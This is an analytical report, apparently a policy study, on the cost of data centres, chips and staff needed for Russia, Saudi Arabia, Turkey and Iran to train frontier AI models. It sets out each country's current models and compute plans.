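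It is unclear whom this favours. A weak team gains more from a good assistant than a strong team does, and any government with a few servers can run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. But the leaders have the best models months before anyone else, and far more chips to run them on. Epoch AI thinks the effect could widen the gap even if the difference in computing stayed the same. A foreign government might also lose access to the best assistants, as happened after the American licensing order of June 2026. It would then have to rely on open-weight models, which can teach a new team a great deal but lag behind the models its competitors use.

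## What each of the four states could build if chips were on sale

How much a state tried to build would determine whether it first ran short of money, people or time. Suppose each of the four governments bought a one-gigawatt data centre for $38 billion and ran it for three years at $0.9 billion a year. Each would pay $40.7 billion, or about $13.6 billion a year if it spread the cost over three budgets. That annual cost is 7% of Russia's military expenditure in 2025, 16% of Saudi Arabia's, 45% of Turkey's and 183% of Iran's (arithmetic).

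### One gigawatt for three years

Staff would add fairly little to the cost. A thousand researchers and engineers at $700,000 each, twice the pay of a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic, would cost $0.7 billion a year. Fifty senior people on $100 million packages, spread over the three years, would add $1.7 billion a year.

The choice of chips matters more. The $38 billion pays for GB200 systems, but a buyer in 2027 would probably want Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that assembles servers for Nvidia, estimates that a Rubin site costs up to $47 billion per gigawatt, plus $1.3 billion a year in electricity, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The extra money would also buy more computing power.

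The table gives the yearly cost of four versions as a share of 2025 military spending. All the figures are calculated, and the staff numbers are assumptions. The last row is for a follower's site about a tenth of the size.

| Version | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW, no staff: $13.6bn | 7% | 16% | 45% | 183% |
| 1 GW, 1,000 staff: $14.3bn | 8% | 17% | 48% | 193% |
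| 1 GW of Rubin chips, 1,000 staff: $17.7bn | 9% | 21% | 59% | 239% |
| 103 MW, 200 staff: $1.5bn | 0.8% | 1.8% | 5% | 21% |

The state would still own the site at the end. Servers bought for $24 billion would be worth about $9 billion after three years if they lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues used (arithmetic).

The closest real project is the one OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) gives a cost of $37.9 billion for one gigawatt, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures for a site in Texas work out to exactly the same price per megawatt, so it probably applied one rate to both. If so, the Abu Dhabi estimate doesn't confirm that the American price holds in the Gulf.

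Abu Dhabi is a better guide to timing. Workers began clearing the land in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028, about 31 months later. A state that broke ground in January 2027 and kept that pace would finish in August 2029. It could easily take longer, since a similar data centre in nearby Ajman has been delayed by more than a year.

By then the site would be well short of the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in early November 2026, and by the end of the month Epoch AI put it at 1,246 megawatts. The ranking lists five American sites that should reach 1.5 to 2.3 gigawatts by 2028. It leaves out projects that have not started construction, so larger sites may exist by 2029. OpenAI alone expects to have ten gigawatts or more in 2027, spread over many sites.

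With 2 million H100-equivalents at 35% utilisation, the state could train a model for three months using about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, eleven times as much as Grok 4's run. The leaders will pass that size in about January 2027 if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, or in September 2027 if growth slows to threefold. The state's first big run would therefore come roughly two to two and a half years after the leaders could have done one that size. This lag is the strongest argument for the view that rising costs outrun state budgets, and it applies to Russia as much as to Turkey.

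### A follower's site

A follower would do well with a tenth of the capacity. The first building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is about this size. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that it draws 103 megawatts, holds the equivalent of 127,000 H100s and cost $3.9 billion. It was fully operational sixteen months after land clearing began. A programme with 200 staff and a tenth of the larger site's running costs would cost about $1.5 billion a year for three years.

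This would be a small site by American standards, with about 9% of the computing power of Colossus 2. But a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has only 7%, according to Epoch AI.

The building could do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, or 70% of the compute in Grok 4's training run. A run the size of Kimi K3's would take three to five days (arithmetic), which leaves nearly the whole year for experiments, reinforcement learning and failed attempts. Russia and Saudi Arabia could pay for such a site without much strain, and Turkey could with some effort. The site would cost Iran the equivalent of a fifth of its military spending.

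### Russia

Russia probably has the strongest home-grown model of the four. Its largest bank, the state-controlled Sber, launched GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in July 2026. Anyone can use the model for free, and developers can download it, according to *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI* (Mitchell, 2026). It has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, and uses Sber's own attention design, which needs less memory to handle long texts.

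Sber's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* lists fifteen tests on which the model averages 60.1, just behind DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025 that averages 61.0. In one programming test, Sber's model fixed 42.6% of the software faults, compared with 44.8% for DeepSeek's model and 8.6% for Sber's previous flagship. It did much worse than DeepSeek V3.2 on command-line tasks, scoring 13.5% against 29.2%.

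DeepSeek has since replaced V3.2 with V4, and even V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier when CAISI tested it in April. GigaChat was therefore probably a year or more behind the best American models at launch.

These are Sber's own scores, and there is some reason to be wary of them. In *Import AI 417*, Clark (2025) found it suspicious that an earlier GigaChat family's score on one coding test jumped from 0.378 for the open model to 0.871 for the closed one. Outsiders can at least rerun the tests on GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, because Sber has published its weights.

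GigaChat 3.5 Ultra does better in Russian. In January 2025, The Moscow Times (2025) wrote that Russian models lagged behind American ones even in Russian. The model now scores 67.3 on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests, compared with 61.7 for DeepSeek V3.2, though Sber's previous model scored 71.2.

Sber may not have needed many chips to train it. Assuming 15 trillion training tokens, the pre-training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which about 1,000 H100s could do in twelve weeks at a rental cost of $4 million (arithmetic). Sber has at least some H100s despite the export controls, since its team listed 32 of them as the hardware for a test of the previous model on the MERA benchmark. Russia's total stock is harder to estimate. In 2021 Yandex, the country's main search company, had about 3,800 of the older A100s in three supercomputers.

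The government's national AI strategy, as revised in February 2024, sets a target of one exaflop (10^18 operations per second) of supercomputing capacity by 2030, up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022. That works out to about 1,000 H100s at the precision used for AI training, or about 15,000 at the higher precision used for scientific work. The first building at Abilene has many times more capacity at either precision.

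Announced spending is also small. In the same month, Vladimir Putin promised at least 700 billion roubles over six years for a national programme called Data Economy, which has to cover everything from internet access to AI. That is roughly $1.3 billion a year at the exchange rate of the time, a little less than the cost of the follower's site. Much of the money for Russian models comes from companies instead. The bank Sber made a profit of about 1.58 trillion roubles ($17 billion) in 2024, more than the yearly cost of the gigawatt programme.

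If chips were on sale, Russia's first shortage would be of people who have operated very large clusters. GigaChat is good evidence that Sber's engineers can design and train a large model, so the view that know-how cannot be bought is too pessimistic about Russia's ability to follow the leading developers. But going from perhaps thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands requires different experience, and many of the Russians best prepared to do it have left the country.

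Yandex lost a business this way in 2024, when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian operations, kept more than a thousand employees abroad, and renamed itself Nebius. Nebius now rents out AI computing in Europe and the United States. Yandex in Russia still develops models, but it built YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in 2025, on top of a model from China's Alibaba.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has legally bought far more computing power than Russia has announced. HUMAIN, its state-backed AI company, began in May 2025 with a plan for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, which its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said would cost up to $77 billion (RCR Wireless' *HUMAIN to launch $10 billion AI fund* (2025)). It has since raised its 2030 target to 3 gigawatts, and it hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, according to Fortune (2025).

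Plans, signed money and working machines are far apart:

| Stage, by November 2026 | HUMAIN |
|---|---|
| Targets | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
| Chip plans | Up to 600,000 from Nvidia over three years; up to 150,000 in Riyadh that Amazon would run |
| Latest Nvidia deal | About 27,000 chips, 84 MW, partly subject to final agreements |
| Money from investors and lenders | $2.6 billion from Saudi Aramco; up to $667 million in financing |
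| Building work | 100 MW at Neom; a contract for another 250 MW |
| In service | An Nvidia cloud and an AMD cluster |

Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reports that the plan for 600,000 chips dates from November 2025. That month the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about 6% of the plan. The anonymous tracking site Saudi Compute lists the same number. That many chips would need about 70 megawatts and cost $2.7 billion, calculated from the power use and prices of the first Abilene building.

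The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that about 6,000 chips from the latest deal should go into service at the end of 2026 and 21,000 Rubin chips from mid-2027. HUMAIN will reserve 50 of the 84 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. At Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, half of the 100 megawatts under construction will go to Nebius under a preliminary agreement (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*). Nebius, whose engineers include people trained at Yandex, may use the Saudi computers to serve customers in other countries.

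HUMAIN is behind its early schedule. In August 2025, Amin expected sites in Riyadh and Dammam to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that the AMD cluster was in service by the end of August 2026. HUMAIN claims that customers use more than 90% of its Nvidia cluster, but Middle East AI News calls the company's current capacity "a far cry" from its targets.

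The money raised so far is also well short of what the targets would cost. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.7 gigawatts would cost about $65 billion. Aramco, the state oil company, has agreed to put in $2.6 billion for 49% of HUMAIN, and the National Infrastructure Fund has signed financing of up to $667 million, which together cover 5% of that. Some customers will bring their own chips, which reduces what HUMAIN has to pay, but the sites would still cost around $24 billion even without servers and networks.

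Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes a financing facility of up to 1.1 billion riyals, about $293 million, to buy chips for 25 megawatts. At American prices, the servers and networks for 25 megawatts would cost about $600 million, so by simple arithmetic HUMAIN would have to find about half the money elsewhere. The rest of the $667 million would pay for substations and grid connections.

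HUMAIN wants to depend less on its shareholders, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). It plans to sign up customers first, then use their contracts to attract lenders and outside investors. It is also seeking $2.5 billion for a domestic infrastructure fund. This is a normal way to finance data centres, but it suggests that the Public Investment Fund, which owns 51% of HUMAIN, will not pay for everything.

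The fund has reason to be careful. Its profit fell by 60% in 2024 to about $6.9 billion, half the yearly cost of the gigawatt programme, and it wrote down its giant construction projects, including Neom, by about $8 billion. Selling nearly half of HUMAIN to Aramco moves some of the cost from the fund to another company controlled by the Saudi state. Aramco's dividends are an important source of government revenue, so the government could still have less to spend.

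Saudi Arabia's AI models have had much less attention than its data centres. HUMAIN's main model is ALLaM, an Arabic language model. The version behind the company's chatbot in 2025 had 34 billion parameters, a small fraction of GigaChat's total. HUMAIN has used Nvidia's open models to improve the chatbot, working with Nvidia, and has agreed with Mistral to develop sovereign AI for the region, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. These partnerships are a sensible way to get a usable model, but they suggest that HUMAIN does not yet have a team that could build a frontier one.

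HUMAIN is due to receive enough computing power to follow Moonshot. The 6,000 Nvidia chips expected by the end of 2026 would match about 15,000 H100s, if each does as much as a GB200 at Abilene. They could complete a final training run of K3's size in three to six weeks (arithmetic). Saudi Arabia's first limit is therefore its lack of an experienced research team. Ready cash is the second, but only if the kingdom wants to use the gigawatt of capacity for its own model instead of renting it to tenants.

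### Saudi Arabia as a test of the assumption

Saudi Arabia is only a partial test of what would happen if chips were on open sale. It can buy Nvidia's best chips legally, but HUMAIN needs American approval for its purchases and cannot count on getting it for later generations of chips. Investors unsure whether the next shipment will arrive may want a higher return or stay away, so the licensing system probably makes the Saudi programme smaller than it would be under open sale.

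But licences do not seem to explain all of the delay. The latest Nvidia deal covers 27,000 chips, fewer than the 35,000 that Washington approved a year earlier, and most are for delivery in 2027. Even if chips were on open sale, HUMAIN would still have to finish buildings, connect them to the grid and find customers. This suggests that a rich state with legal access to chips would need several years to bring the gigawatts of computing capacity it announced into operation.

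Saudi Arabia has not tried to produce a frontier model, so it is a poor test of whether money can produce one. HUMAIN earns money by renting out computers, much as Abu Dhabi does, and hosting a customer's training run does not teach the host how to train a model. A fairer test, which the kingdom could afford now, would be a Saudi laboratory with 100 megawatts reserved for it and the freedom to hire anyone.

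War could also raise the price. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport on 10 October 2026 killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed its largest investment conference until the following year. Lenders may charge more interest on a data center within range of such attacks.

### Turkey

The assumption that chips are on sale may be closer to the truth for Turkey than for Saudi Arabia. The American chip rules in force in late 2025 required licences for sales to the Gulf states but generally not to Turkey, a member of NATO. As far as is publicly known, no Turkish developer had built anything close to the follower's site. This suggests that something other than export controls is holding Turkey back, most likely a lack of money and of ambition to lead.

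National plans have concentrated on using AI. The strategy for 2021 to 2025 aimed to raise AI's contribution to GDP to 5% and the number of people working in the field to 50,000. In 2024 the government announced HIT-30, a programme of $30 billion in incentives for high-technology industry up to 2030. The incentives also have to cover semiconductors, batteries and electric cars, and companies receive them only if they invest, so the $30 billion is not a budget for AI.

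Foreign investment is more visible. In November 2025 Google and Turkcell, Turkey's largest mobile operator, announced a cloud centre in the country. Google would invest about $2 billion over ten years, and Turkcell would invest $1 billion by 2032. The $3 billion total would not quite pay for the first building at Abilene. The centre would also serve ordinary business customers, and Google would keep control of its technology.

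Turkish models are small. The Istanbul software company VNGRS trained Kumru, a model with 7.4 billion parameters, from scratch on 300 billion tokens and released it in October 2025. By the usual formula, that took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $20,000 of rented H100 time. Kimi K3's pre-training run took around a thousand times as much compute (arithmetic). Kumru is evidence that Turkey has engineers who can train a model from scratch, at a scale where a single fault rarely matters. The drone maker Baykar has also supported a Turkish model.

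Baykar is also the best evidence that Turkey could do more. It became one of the world's leading exporters of armed drones within about a decade, with the state as its main early customer. A similar company could build language models for the armed forces and sell them abroad. But Baykar won customers as a follower, with aircraft that were cheaper than American ones and good enough for the job. A company that took the same approach to language models would have to compete with Chinese developers, who already give such models away.

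Turkey's first limit is hard currency. The gigawatt programme would cost $13.6 billion a year, about twice the fund that pays for the domestic arms industry. The follower's version would cost $1.5 billion a year, or 23% of that fund. Turkey could afford this by delaying other weapons, but it would have to pay mostly in dollars, and the falling lira would raise the cost in lira every year. Turkey could afford one frontier training run, but not the site needed to keep producing new models.

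### Iran

In March 2025 Iran's vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, presented a prototype of a national AI platform. Researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran did much of the work. They designed the platform to keep running when Iran loses its connection to the global internet, which the government itself has often shut down. Because the platform uses open-source models, the prototype is evidence of skill in running and adapting models, which is easier than training one.

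The recent conflicts have made an ambitious programme harder to pay for. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions came back into force that September. The government has damage to repair and weapons to replace. A frontier model would have to compete with missiles and air defences for oil money, and with food and fuel subsidies for the rest of the budget.

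Iran's first obstacle would be money. The gigawatt programme would take about 37% of its public budget, on the rough estimate of $37 billion. Even the follower's site would cost 4% of the budget each year, nearly twice what its science institutions receive (own calculation). Hidden oil revenue could make that affordable for a year or two if the leadership wanted it as badly as Pakistan's leadership wanted the bomb.

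Iran could easily afford a smaller site. At the Abilene price, a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million, or 5% of Iran's military spending for one year. It would hold the equivalent of about 12,000 H100s and could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in a little over nine days (arithmetic). A competent team could use it to adapt the best open-weight models to Persian, train its own mid-sized models and do a good deal of cyber research. For Iran, the argument that catching up is cheap is strongest at this scale, since the alternative is to spend several times as much and still be years behind.

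Electricity would be the next problem. Iran has had regular power cuts in recent summers, when demand has exceeded supply by more than 10 gigawatts and the authorities have closed offices and factories to save power. The grid could easily carry a 10-megawatt site, but a one-gigawatt site would need its own power station, burning gas that Iran already runs short of in winter.
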